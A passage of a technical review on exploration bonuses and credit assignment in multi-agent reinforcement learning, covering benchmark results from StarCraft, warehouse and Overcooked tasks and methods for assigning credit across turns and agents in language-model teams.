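Before their first win in the mixed battle, the ICRL agents had already gone from running away to standing still and shooting. MAPPO never won there with noise added to its actions or parameters, or with a bonus for varied actions. Relabelling alone wasn't enough, since IHER, which also relabels outcomes as goals, won nothing in 8 million steps, by which time ICRL was winning 82% of battles. ICRL's advantage was smaller in battles with random starting positions and unit types, where MAPPO did better with five agents and ICRL with ten. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that the randomness helped the reward-based methods explore.

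The comparison also gave ICRL more information than MAPPO. Total enemy health falls gradually, so even from a lost battle, ICRL's critic can learn what brings that total closer to zero, while MAPPO receives only the result. Nimonkar and colleagues tested whether their choice of goal mattered by using a full game state as the goal instead, and ICRL did even better. But a full state still includes every enemy's health, so the test did not remove this extra information.

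ICRL still involves a form of intrinsic reward. In *Demystifying The Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-Conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a single-agent version maximises implicit rewards, even though the environment supplies none. According to Nimonkar and colleagues' summary, the learned representation steers the agent away from routes that have already failed.

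In the two-plate task, the goal would be the joint position in which each robot is on its own plate. From any episode, a robot's critic could learn that moving right leads to positions further right, and apply this to a plate the robot had never visited. Since the objective is to spend as much time as possible in the goal state, each robot should walk to its plate and wait there for the other. The 40-step delay would no longer matter, because the robots would learn from their positions instead of the reward.

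This works only if the designer knows where the plates are, which a useful shaping potential also requires. If the designer knows only that some joint position gives a reward, the goal can only be "receive a reward of 1". Every episode before the first success then has the same outcome, a reward of zero, so the critic has no differences in outcome to learn from. Nimonkar and colleagues propose goals of this sort for several tasks, such as receiving the maximum reward in a puzzle called Switch Riddle, but they don't test them.

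A goal state also leaves agent credit assignment mostly unsolved. Each agent's critic links that agent's own actions to what the whole team achieved. A wandering third robot's moves would therefore look equally good on average, but only after enough episodes to cancel out its teammates' effect. The StarCraft agents learned to divide up roles despite this. None of the experiments included a task like the lasers, where one agent must hold a position only so that another can get through.

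## Do these methods work outside the environments they were tested on?

A method can fail to carry over in two ways. Agents trained with it from scratch in a new environment may not learn, or agents that learned well may fail when someone moves the walls or replaces a teammate. To test for the first failure with the two robots, researchers would use the same bonus to train new robots in a warehouse. To test for the second, they would take the trained robots and, without further training, move the plates or swap one robot for a robot from another team.

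### Curiosity bonuses on other Atari games

Scores on Montezuma's Revenge rose as researchers invented new bonuses, but the learning algorithms and the amount of training changed at the same time. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, separated these effects by giving pseudo-counts, ICM and RND the same learner, a strong value-based agent called Rainbow, and the same 200 million frames of play. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge alone, then ran it on other games with those settings. They also tested ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability and otherwise takes the action it values most.

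On Montezuma's Revenge, ε-greedy did poorly and the bonuses scored higher. Pseudo-counts, the oldest bonus, reached about 5,000 points and matched the newer ones. Every bonus beat the score in its original paper, mostly because Rainbow is a better learner than the agents used there.

The bonuses did not keep their advantage on other games. On five of six games known for hard exploration, they did no better than ε-greedy, and on Gravitar ε-greedy scored much higher. On a set of mostly easy games, pseudo-counts lowered the score in every game but Seaquest, while RND and ICM only matched ε-greedy. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that earlier progress on the hard games may have come from better credit assignment rather than the bonuses.

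The test put RND at a particular disadvantage. It used only the prediction-error bonus, without the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had found important, and ran for a tenth of the frames used in most of their runs. RND might still reach high scores with longer training, but the test does show that success on the one game everyone tuned for is a poor predictor of success on other games.

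### Credit assignment on sparse team tasks

Papoudakis and colleagues ran nine standard multi-agent algorithms on 25 cooperative tasks, with five training runs each, using different random seeds. They tuned every algorithm separately for each environment, on one task per environment. None of the nine uses a curiosity bonus, and the researchers left exploration methods to future work. Three of the algorithms, COMA, VDN and QMIX, assign credit to individual agents, so the study is an independent test of credit assignment.

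VDN and QMIX did well on the StarCraft battles but learned almost nothing in the warehouse. On the smallest map with four robots, MAPPO earned a return of 49.4 for delivering shelves, while VDN earned 0.8 and QMIX 0.3. VDN and QMIX were given only a tenth as much experience as MAPPO because they can reuse old episodes. COMA had as much experience as MAPPO and still earned only 1.2. MAA2C, a plain actor-critic method whose critic sees the whole team but does not divide credit among the agents, earned 32.5. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute COMA's weakness to very noisy estimates of its counterfactual advantage.

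Two small games in the same study require no exploration of a map. In one, two agents earn 10 if one picks the first of three actions and the other picks the third. They lose 25 or more if both pick the first or both pick the third, and they earn 2 if both pick the second. The best possible total over 25 rounds is 250, but with penalties of 25 to 100, all nine algorithms ended at about 50, the total for always picking the safe second action. QMIX failed in the same way when stepping onto a plate alone cost the team a reward, and in this game the other ways of assigning credit did no better.

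### The 2025 benchmark

Papadopoulos and colleagues put four exploration methods through the same kind of test, alongside seven standard algorithms. Each of the four extends a standard algorithm:

- **EMC** adds a curiosity bonus for surprising Q-values to QPLEX.
- **MASER** adds subgoals, which it picks from stored experience using Q-values, to QMIX.
- **EOI** adds a reward for individuality, which pushes agents to behave differently from one another, to MAA2C.
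- **CDS** also encourages agents to differ, but makes them share their most useful experience. It extends QPLEX.

These methods became known for their results on StarCraft or simulated football. The benchmark excluded both and used tasks in which the team faces no opponent. On a given task, every algorithm ran with five seeds and the same number of training steps. The table lists each exploration method next to the algorithm it extends. Higher scores are better on every task, including Pressure Plate, where the scores are negative.

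| Task | QPLEX | EMC | CDS | QMIX | MASER | MAA2C | EOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 8 × 8, 3 agents | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Foraging, 12 × 12, 2 agents | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Foraging, 20 × 20, 5 agents | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 2 robots | 0.61 | 1.66 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.25 | 6.58 |
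| Warehouse, tiny, 4 robots | 11.73 | 0.00 | 27.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.87 | 12.09 |
| Overcooked, cramped room | 87 | 0 | 187 | 0 | 0 | 287 | 280 |
| Pressure Plate, 4 agents | −652 | −4,518 | −1,926 | −211 | −88 | −282 | −3,051 |
| Pressure Plate, 6 agents | −5,184 | −12,348 | −8,068 | −3,462 | −5,257 | −547 | −9,221 |

The 8-by-8 foraging task gives better evidence than the 20-by-20 task that the extensions can hurt performance. On the 8-by-8 task, all three standard algorithms in the table learned something, while all four extensions scored zero. On the 20-by-20 task, plain MAA2C scored 0.78 and the exploration methods EMC and MASER scored 0.01, but QPLEX and QMIX, which EMC and MASER extend, also scored about zero. Much of that gap may therefore come from the difference between actor-critic methods and value factorisation.

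Some methods did perform well, though. CDS was among the best in the warehouse and on the particle task where agents cover landmarks. MASER scored highest of all eleven algorithms on Pressure Plate with four agents. EOI scored highest with two robots in the tiny warehouse, but its lead was well within the spread between runs.

Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the failures of EMC and MASER to their use of Q-values to direct exploration. When agents rarely receive rewards, Q-values carry no useful information, and the bonus leads agents to pursue irrelevant targets. EMC's fairly good score of 0.87 on the 12-by-12 foraging task fits this explanation, because rewards are easier to obtain there. MASER's success on Pressure Plate may fit too. Although the task is classed as sparse, scores in the negative thousands suggest that agents receive penalties along the way, which would give Q-values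 something to learn from. The proposed explanation for EOI's failures is that rewarding individuality hinders tasks where all agents must act together.

EMC was also very slow to train, averaging 19 days in the warehouse, compared with 9 hours for MAA2C and under three days for QPLEX. In Overcooked it took nearly two weeks, and the results for two of the three kitchens are missing.

The benchmark's main weakness is its hyperparameter settings. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the newer methods with the values recommended for hard tasks in the original papers, without extensive tuning. For EMC and MASER, those values come from StarCraft. Results with curiosity bonuses depend heavily on the bonus weight, and a weight that suits a battle with frequent rewards could easily be wrong for a warehouse where the reward is nearly always zero. MAA2C, MAPPO, COMA and QMIX ran with the defaults of a code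 library whose developers had designed the foraging and warehouse tasks.

An earlier result suggests that tuning matters. In the paper that introduced COE, a method that counts combinations of actions, EMC was tuned by the same procedure as every other method and beat plain QMIX on all six sparse tasks, four of them foraging. Those foraging maps were smaller than 20 by 20, so this result doesn't directly contradict the benchmark's. The benchmark is best read as measuring how well a published method works off the shelf, more than how well it could work after careful tuning.

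It also revised Papoudakis and colleagues' earlier inference that value factorisation needs fairly dense rewards. QPLEX learned in the four-robot warehouse when trained for 40 million steps instead of 4 million, although its results varied enormously between runs. QMIX still learned nothing there.

### Methods that held up on several suites

Some newer methods have done well in more than one family of environments. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of them, SMPE², which extends MAA2C. Each agent uses one network to compress its observation oᵢ into a short code zᵢ, called its belief, and a second network tries to reconstruct the teammates' observations from that code. Much of what teammates see is useless to the agent or impossible to guess, so a learned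 filter w, with values between 0 and 1, gives those parts less weight. A second critic trains the filter to keep whatever helps to predict the team's return. The agent acts on both its belief and its own history.

The bonus counts beliefs instead of observations:

rᵢ = 1/√n(zᵢ)

where n(zᵢ) is the number of times the agent has had this belief or one very like it. An agent therefore has a reason to seek observations that change its picture of the whole team's situation. These observations are also new targets for its teammates' networks, which have to learn to predict them.

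SMPE² outperformed the methods it was compared with on particle, foraging and warehouse tasks, with six seeds per task. It fully solved an 11-by-11 foraging task on which ten of the eleven algorithms in the 2025 benchmark had scored zero and the other, QMIX, had scored 0.08. Without the bonus, it failed completely on the sparse-reward tasks in the ablation. It also did worse when it counted raw observations instead of beliefs.

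The SMPE² results are good evidence that a novelty bonus can help a team when agents count the right thing. But two of the people who developed SMPE² also worked on the benchmark, so they knew which tasks other methods had failed on. SMPE² used the bonus only in the foraging and warehouse environments, which are both grid worlds. EFXplorer, from *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, did well in more varied environments, but mostly with frequent rewards. Nobody outside the original groups seems to have re-tested either method.

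### A new layout in every episode

In all the retraining tests, agents practise on the same task they are later evaluated on. A warehouse robot that works in only one warehouse is of limited use, so the next step is to change the layout from episode to episode, but this disrupts the most common kind of curiosity bonus.

A lifetime bonus fades over all of training, while a per-episode bonus, like the one in Never Give Up, starts afresh each time. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared the two for a single agent crossing a series of rooms with lava for walls. The only reward was at the exit, and touching the lava ended the episode. Both bonuses counted the agent's position on the map. The researchers varied how many different maps the agent met in training and measured its average reward over five runs:

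| Number of different maps | Lifetime bonus | Per-episode bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| A new map every time | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The lifetime bonus fails because it treats the same coordinates on two maps as the same place. An agent that has used up the bonus in the top left corner through repeated visits gets none for exploring that corner on a new map, even if the exit is there.

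Per-episode bonuses have a different weakness. Suppose there are several long corridors, each of which takes a whole episode to walk, and only one leads to a reward. A per-episode bonus is the same for every corridor in every episode, so the agent has no reason to switch. A lifetime bonus runs out in one corridor, so the agent tries the next. On a fixed map of this kind, agents scored 0.96 with the lifetime bonus and 0.10 with the per-episode bonus.

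What the agent counts matters as much as when the count restarts. The game prints messages such as "The door opens!", which indicate progress on any map. An agent whose lifetime bonus counted these messages instead of positions scored 0.99, even with a new map in every episode. Henaff and colleagues conclude that a lifetime bonus works if the valuable features are the same in every episode and fails if they change.

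If the plates in the two-plate task moved in every episode, a lifetime count of joint positions would soon be useless. A per-episode count would still reward exploration, but an episode of 140 steps covers at most 140 of the 10,000 joint positions, so the robots would find the plates at most 1.4% of the time.

Multiplying the lifetime and per-episode bonuses scored well on all the small tasks, from 0.83 to 0.99. Adding them worked less well on a larger set of 16 MiniHack dungeon puzzles. The lifetime bonus shrinks during training while the per-episode bonus doesn't, so the lifetime bonus eventually has no effect on the sum. With image inputs, the combined bonus nearly matched RND on Montezuma's Revenge, but it did worse than a per-episode bonus alone in photorealistic houses.

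Many earlier methods for environments whose layout changes between episodes already counted how often the agent had seen each observation in the current episode, though their papers treated this as a detail. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) removed the count from three of these methods, and all three stopped learning. But the count can also fail. NovelD, one of the methods, failed in MiniHack because the screen includes a clock, which makes every observation unique. Counting only positions worked on one task but not on another, and counting only messages worked on the second task but not on the first.

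Their replacement, E3B, avoids choosing by hand. It learns features φ with an inverse model like ICM's and pays

φ(sₜ)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(sₜ), where C = Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the earlier steps of the episode, and λI keeps C invertible. The bonus is large when the current observation's features point in a direction that was rare among earlier observations in the episode. If every state had its own separate feature, the bonus would be about 1/N, where N is the number of visits to that state in this episode. E3B beat earlier methods across the 16 MiniHack tasks.

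These agents all work alone, but teams have the same problem. Foraging puts the food in new places each episode, so a place that was worthless in one episode may hold food in the next. SMPE² keeps lifetime counts and still does well in foraging. This may be because its beliefs, like the messages, record things that mean the same on every map, but its developers did not test that explanation.

### Battles that agents can learn by heart

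In the standard maps of the StarCraft challenge, where most team methods have been shown to work, each unit has the same type and starts in nearly the same place in every battle. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that could see only the step number and which unit they controlled. These agents were effectively playing back a fixed script, yet with MAPPO they did as well as normal agents on several maps and won many battles on others. The script failed under both MAPPO and QMIX on only four maps.

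The same researchers then hid every feature from a trained QMIX value function and predicted its values from the step number alone. The error was only 5 to 10% of the average value for most of the episode. A redistribution network might therefore learn that the reward usually comes around a certain step without learning what the agents did to earn it.

SMACv2 randomises unit types and starting positions for every battle and gives units their true sight and attack ranges. The script learned no good policy on any of its maps. QMIX, MAPPO, independent PPO and QPLEX all did much worse than on the old maps, and won very few battles when the enemy had extra units. MAPPO and independent PPO performed almost identically, which suggests MAPPO's centralised critic added little. QPLEX did worse than QMIX on several maps, although it can represent more value functions.

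In a harder version, only the first unit to spot an enemy can keep seeing it, so the others depend on that unit's behaviour for information. QMIX and MAPPO nearly solved some of these battles when every unit could see the enemy, but could hardly manage them when only the first unit could. The results show how much the success of standard training depends on fixed battles. Ellis and colleagues did not test curiosity bonuses or redistribution, so the results leave open whether either would help in random battles.

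### Unfamiliar teammates

Agents that train together develop conventions. Suppose either robot may use either plate. In one training run, the first robot always goes left and the second always goes right. In another run, they do the reverse. Both teams do perfectly, but if the first robot of one team is paired with the second robot of the other, both go to the same plate and neither earns anything.

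Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work with unfamiliar partners without further training. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes that agents may fail to cooperate even with agents that the same algorithm trained from a different random seed. Researchers measure this problem with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) illustrates the problem with one agent that has learned to always pick green and another that has learned to always pick purple. It proposes letting each agent see and respond to what its partner is attending to.

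The usual remedy is to train with many different partners, but Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that this often isn't enough. Their method blocks parts of the state during training, which creates many virtual versions of the task and exposes agents to a wider range of imperfect partners. They report better results with unseen partners, including people.

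Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the layout and the partner at the same time. Their method, CECP, first trains a pool of agents on thousands of generated layouts by self-play, in which an agent's partner is a copy of itself. The pool includes copies saved early in training, so that some partners are unskilled. A new agent then learns to work with partners from this pool, again on changing layouts.

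In one of their tests, which is similar to the two plates, two agents must both reach the same goal, out of two, and stay there. Agents trained with fixed goal positions failed when the goals moved. Agents trained by self-play on many layouts handled new goal positions but did worse with partners they hadn't trained with. When both the goal positions and the partner were new, these agents earned about half as much reward as CECP.

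In Overcooked, most of the rival methods trained separately on each of the five standard kitchens, while CECP never saw those kitchens before the test. CECP still had the best average score with unfamiliar AI partners. On 100 further kitchens, the single-kitchen methods failed, as expected. Seventy-three people also played with CECP and five other agents in two of the kitchens. CECP scored highest with them, and they rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

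These results bear on curiosity indirectly. PACE, which gives its agent an extra reward for identifying its partner, did worse than CECP, which has no such bonus. Instead, CECP's network must predict the next state from its memory and its own action. ICM's forward model works much the same way, but in CECP the prediction error only trains the network and doesn't reward the agent. The network doesn't see the partner's action, so it has to anticipate the partner to predict well. With a curiosity bonus, the same missing information makes a teammate a "noisy television", a source of unpredictable events that the agent is rewarded for watching. In CECP, the prediction task teaches the agent about its partner, and removing the task clearly lowered the cross-play scores.

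*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), which comes from outside this line of work, found that off-the-shelf coding agents set new records for cross-play in a revised Overcooked and in the game Yokai. The agents were told to aim for high scores with unseen partners, but they got feedback only from playing with copies of themselves. Agents from different model families also worked well together, including on newly designed kitchens.

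The experiments on curiosity bonuses and reward redistribution in the previous sections all seem to have tested agents with the teammates they trained with, so there is little direct evidence on how well either kind of method works with unfamiliar teammates. Agent credit assignment might even make a team's conventions more specific to its members, because it rewards each agent for whatever works with its current partners.

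### Why published results look better than they are

Researchers usually test a new method in a few environments they choose themselves, and several habits push the reported numbers up. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperative teams. A third gave no proper measure of uncertainty, and many used a single environment. Reported win rates for QMIX on one StarCraft map differed widely between papers, and still differed after the researchers matched the game version, the length of training and every other detail the papers mentioned.

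The choice of maps alone can change a conclusion. Gorsane and colleagues took the original data from the StarCraft challenge, where QMIX beats VDN over 14 maps, and kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, which is a normal selection for a paper. The difference between QMIX and VDN disappeared, and VDN seemed to learn faster.

*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up covering 29 papers from later in 2022, found little improvement. The share of papers reporting the number of evaluation runs fell from 75% to 63%, and QMIX's results still varied widely on all but the easiest maps.

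Too few seeds make it hard to tell a better method from a lucky one. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran its methods on eight tasks with 20 seeds. With only three of those seeds, the confidence intervals overlapped for most of training and the order of the methods was unclear. The intervals averaged about 90% wide with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Results for teams commonly rest on three to five seeds, so many of the smaller gains in this literature could be noise. Large gaps, such as a win rate of 84% against zero, are much less likely to be.

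Tuning a method separately for each task also makes it look better than it is, especially if competing methods get less tuning. A better procedure is to tune every method on a few tasks and then test it on others, as the Atari re-test did. *Coordination Matters* (2026) chooses settings on one small, one medium and one large problem and reuses them for the rest of its benchmark. *GARDEN* (2026), which designs rewards for teams automatically, develops each reward once and then trains on every held-out scenario, using the same ten seeds for each reward. The paper notes that its developers had already looked at one held-out scenario in pilot runs, and that the ten seeds don't show how much the result would vary if the search for a reward were rerun.

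### Has anyone tested reward redistribution independently?

There seems to be no independent benchmark of reward redistribution methods like the one Ali Taïga and colleagues ran for exploration bonuses on Atari. The comparisons come from papers that introduce a new method and test it against older ones, as Kapoor and colleagues did with TAR².

Papers that introduce new methods also retest older ones, and the older ones usually lose. RUDDER failed on the particle tasks chosen for the AREL paper, and AREL's performance sometimes collapsed in the football drills chosen for the TAR² paper. The older methods may transfer badly, or they may have been tuned less than the new ones, as was partly the case in the TAR² study.

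Most of the tests also share a bias, because they artificially delay ordinary per-step rewards. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation (2025)* does the same with simulated walkers and a lunar lander. It measured the correlation between the hidden rewards of neighbouring steps, which was 0.55 for a four-legged walker, 0.30 for a two-legged one and −0.13 for the lander. When neighbouring steps earn similar rewards, a method that spreads the return smoothly starts close to the true rewards. A reward for a single event, such as two robots standing on their plates, lacks this smoothness.

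The warehouse and Overcooked would make a fairer test because delay is part of those tasks. In the warehouse, QMIX had too few successes for reward redistribution to work with, but MAPPO reached a return of 17.1 with four robots in the tiny layout of the 2025 benchmark. Adding AREL, STAS or TAR² to MAPPO there, with equal tuning for each, would show whether these methods can credit a delivery to the robot that picked up the shelf.

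## Do they work for teams of language-model agents?

A language-model agent works on a task over many turns. On each turn, the model writes a message or calls a tool, such as a search engine or code editor, and then reads the reply. The reward usually comes from one check at the end, such as whether the answer was right. This is an episodic reward, and if several agents worked on the task, it is also a team reward, so credit has to be assigned across both turns and agents.

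In a survey of 69 papers up to the end of July 2026, Zhang writes that agent runs last from 10 to more than 100 turns and often use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Of the 56 papers that introduce a credit assignment method, only four deal with more than one agent.

### One score for every token

Most of these methods build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It has no critic, because a critic as large as the language model takes a lot of memory and is hard to train on rare rewards. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the runs. The advantage of run i is

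Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is the reward of the run, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose two of eight runs succeed and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a successful run has an advantage of 1.73 and a failed one −0.58. Every token that the model wrote in a run gets the advantage of that run.

GRPO therefore has the same weakness as REINFORCE. If an agent opens the wrong file on turn 3 and then takes sixty sensible actions, every action gets the same penalty. These errors cancel out over enough runs, but each run takes a lot of compute. Zhang describes an "echo trap", in which agents trained this way start to repeat themselves because the updates are too noisy to separate useful actions from redundant ones.

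Sparse rewards are a problem for GRPO too. When every run in a group fails, all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. If the model succeeds in 1% of attempts, 92% of groups of eight contain no success.

### Which turns mattered?

Hindsight credit assignment, in its original form, trains a separate network to estimate how much more likely an action becomes once the outcome is known. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the language model itself, in a method called HCAPO. The algorithm adds the successful final state to the model's prompt and reads off the probability that the model now gives to each action it took, averaged over the tokens of the action. Call this hₜ. The weight of the action is

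ρₜ = hₜ / (average of h over the run)

limited to a fixed range. Multiplying ρₜ by the discounted reward gives the credit for the step, which HCAPO standardises and adds to the GRPO advantage.

HCAPO's denominator is a weak point because it averages over different actions, whereas the original ratio divides by the policy's usual probability for the same action. For example, a routine action might have a probability of 0.9 with or without knowledge of the outcome, while a decisive one rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The original ratios are 1 and 2.5, so the decisive action gets more credit. If the run's average is 0.6, HCAPO's weights are 1.5 and 0.83, so the routine action gets more. HCAPO also can't separate good moves from bad ones in a failed run, because the reward it multiplies is zero.

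It still clearly beat GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, success rose from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played in text, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent also finished WebShop tasks in about 5.8 steps instead of 7.8. But GiGPO, an earlier method that compares runs in which the agent reached the same state and then acted differently, had already reached 90.8% and 72.8%. The lead over GiGPO is well within the spread between runs, and Tan and colleagues took the scores for competing methods from earlier papers instead of rerunning them.

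*GraphHCA* computes the original ratio without asking the model. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, show that if each action leads to one definite next state, Bayes' rule reduces the ratio to

h(a|s, success) / π(a|s) = Φ(s′) / Φ(s)

Here Φ(s) is the chance of eventual success from state s, and s′ is the next state. In the key-and-door example, the chance of success is 0.2 before the agent picks up the key and 0.5 afterwards. The ratio is again 2.5, and the credit is its logarithm, 0.92.

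To estimate Φ, the algorithm merges identical states from all the runs in a group into one graph. It weights each link by how often the agent took it, and works backwards from the end states, which are worth 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each step back multiplies the value by a discount, so detours lower a state's value. With a discount of 0.9, a state that always leads to success in one step is worth 0.9, and one that always does so in three steps is worth 0.73. A good early move in a failed run can therefore get credit if another run succeeded from the state it led to.

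On ALFWorld, GraphHCA scored up to 24.6 points above GRPO and up to 4.7 points above the best competing method that assigns credit to individual steps. This gain depends on different runs visiting the same states. If only one run visits a state, the step gets no credit beyond its GRPO advantage, and in an open-ended conversation almost every state is unique. The formula also suits teams poorly because a teammate can reply differently to the same message, and a lucky reply would raise the credit of the message before it.

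In *Self-Credit*, published in October 2026, the agent names its own important turns. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, start from the fact that long runs overflow the text a model can take in at once, so the agent has to replace its history with a summary. They make the summary cite the turns that supplied the key evidence, and cited turns in successful runs get extra credit. A model could exploit this by citing everything, so the algorithm compares citations across the group:

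| Runs that cite a matching turn | Effect in a successful run | Effect in a failed run |
|---|---|---|
| At least two successful, no failed | Largest increase in credit | |
| At least two failed, no successful | | Up to a larger penalty |
| Some of each | No change | No change |
| Only this run | Standard increase | No change |

Two searches match if they retrieve largely the same documents. One example question asks when the Catherine named after Franco Silva's birthplace died. If successful and failed runs all looked up the birthplace, that search gets no extra credit. A search for the right Catherine, which only the successful runs made, gets the most credit.

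On BrowseComp-Plus, where agents answer multi-step questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, training with Self-Credit raised accuracy by 37.0 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 36.2 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. The strongest rival training methods scored 8.5 and 5.6 points lower. The test has only 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions. Gains of 4.9 and 4.7 points on two other research benchmarks, GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch, make it less likely that the lead is due to luck. The comparison across runs assumes that turns contribute independently to the outcome, which is false when one turn is useful only because of another, as with the key and the door.

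### Changing one message and running the rest

For a team, the most direct method is to change one message and see what happens. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, do this with a method called C3. It gives credit to one message at a time:

1. Run the team once and record everything that the agents read and write.
2. Go back to one message and have the same agent write several alternatives from the same context.
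3. For each alternative, let the rest of the team carry on to the end several times, and average the rewards.
4. Credit each alternative with its average minus the average of the other alternatives.

COMA asks a similar question, but has a critic predict the answer. C3 runs the experiment.

In the main training set-up, one agent plans the solution to a maths problem and another carries it out. For each problem, the planner writes two plans and the solver writes four answers to each. If three of the four answers are right under the first plan and one of four under the second, the plans get credits of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The solver's credit for each answer is that answer's score, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, minus the average score of the other three answers to the same plan. Under the first plan, a right answer gets 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 and the wrong one gets −1. Under the second,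 the right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets −0.33, so the solver gets the most credit for a right answer from a poor plan. The team writes 10 messages per problem, compared with 16 for eight separate runs.

Chen and colleagues checked C3's credit against a reference made from 16 fresh continuations of each alternative. Using four continuations, C3 ranked the alternatives with a correlation of 0.69 to the reference. Two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3's result was about as high as this test could show. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29, and two or four times as much data did not bring it up to C3's level. The critic's one advantage is that it needs no new runs for each message.

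This evidence comes from a chain of two agents. In longer teams the noise in each credit behaves predictably. With n alternatives, c continuations each and a variance of σ² in the reward of a continuation, the variance of the credit is

σ² n / (c (n − 1))

With four alternatives, four continuations and a 50% success rate, that is a standard error of 0.29. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, and measured noise stayed within 10% of it for teams with 2 to 10 decision points. But the differences that the credit has to detect can shrink. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of the first agent's messages into two halves and measured how well the two rankings agreed:

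| Team | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|
| Chain of 2 agents | 0.64 |
| Chain of 3 agents | 0.16 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers and an integrator | 0.28 |
| Chain of 5 agents | 0.15 |
| Chain of 10 agents | 0.01 |

In the ten-agent chain, the first agent's choice of words made almost no difference to the outcome. Its credit is still unbiased, but nearly all of it is noise. From the reported variances, matching the agreement in the two-agent chain would take roughly a hundred continuations per alternative, instead of the two in each half. Each continuation would rerun every agent after the first.

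C3 also trained a better team. With a 4-billion-parameter model and answers of at most 512 tokens, the pair solved 82.8% of the MATH500 problems, averaged over five training runs. The averages were 69.3% for MAPPO and 74.5% for MAGRPO, which gives every agent the GRPO score of the run. On two easier benchmarks, C3 and MAGRPO were nearly equal. With answers of up to 2,048 tokens, C3 improved on the untrained model by 2.3 points over four benchmarks, and MAPPO improved on it by 1.2 points, but only one model was trained with each method. C3 used 37% fewer training tokens.

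### When the record is the whole state

C3's credit is unbiased only if the written record, or trace, is the complete state of the team. Restoring the text up to a given message must give every later event the same probability as restoring the real situation. The maths pair meets this condition by design, because each agent reads only the problem, fixed instructions and earlier messages.

Physical environments rarely meet the condition. Suppose each robot in the two-plate example records only whether it is on its plate. To try a different move at step 60, an experimenter would have to put both robots back in their exact cells and reset the countdown to any pending reward. This is possible in a simulator that saves its state, but not in a warehouse.

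Language agents lose the same property once they act on the outside world. An agent that has sent an email or edited a live database can't undo it by deleting text from its log. Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the log records every tool result, memory and decision about who speaks next, the credit is unbiased. If something random is missing, the algorithm can draw it again from the same distribution, which adds noise. If anything else is missing, there is no guarantee that the credit is unbiased, and Zhang's coin-toss argument shows that even its sign may be unknowable.

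Zhang notes that feeding even a complete text record back into a model is not quite the same as resuming the original computation. The survey recommends repeating identical branches to measure the noise this adds.

### Removing an agent instead of changing its message

It takes less computation to estimate how the team would have done without one of its agents. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for a pair in which a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver gives the answer. The method, CCPO, sets the Thinker's credit to the pair's reward minus the reward of the Solver working alone, so the Thinker earns nothing if the Solver would have been right anyway. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver learns from a blend of the team and solo results.

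The Solver's solo attempt is a safe baseline, like COMA's, because it doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. Chen and colleagues point out that removal still differs from C3. It measures the value of the agent's presence instead of the particular message, because the teammates read an empty space they would never normally see. The ranking of alternative messages stays the same, but credits for different agents are no longer comparable.

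The gains from CCPO were small. Across four models trained with GRPO, it beat a shared reward on MATH500 by 1.0 to 2.2 points. On AMC23, a small set of competition problems, it scored 10 points higher with one model and 12.5 lower with another. CCPO also used extra runs, so the comparison favours it. When Li and colleagues changed the optimiser, letting the agents grade themselves and each other did at least as well on MATH500 as removing one of them. These grades could move a reward at most 0.2 from an external checker's verdict.

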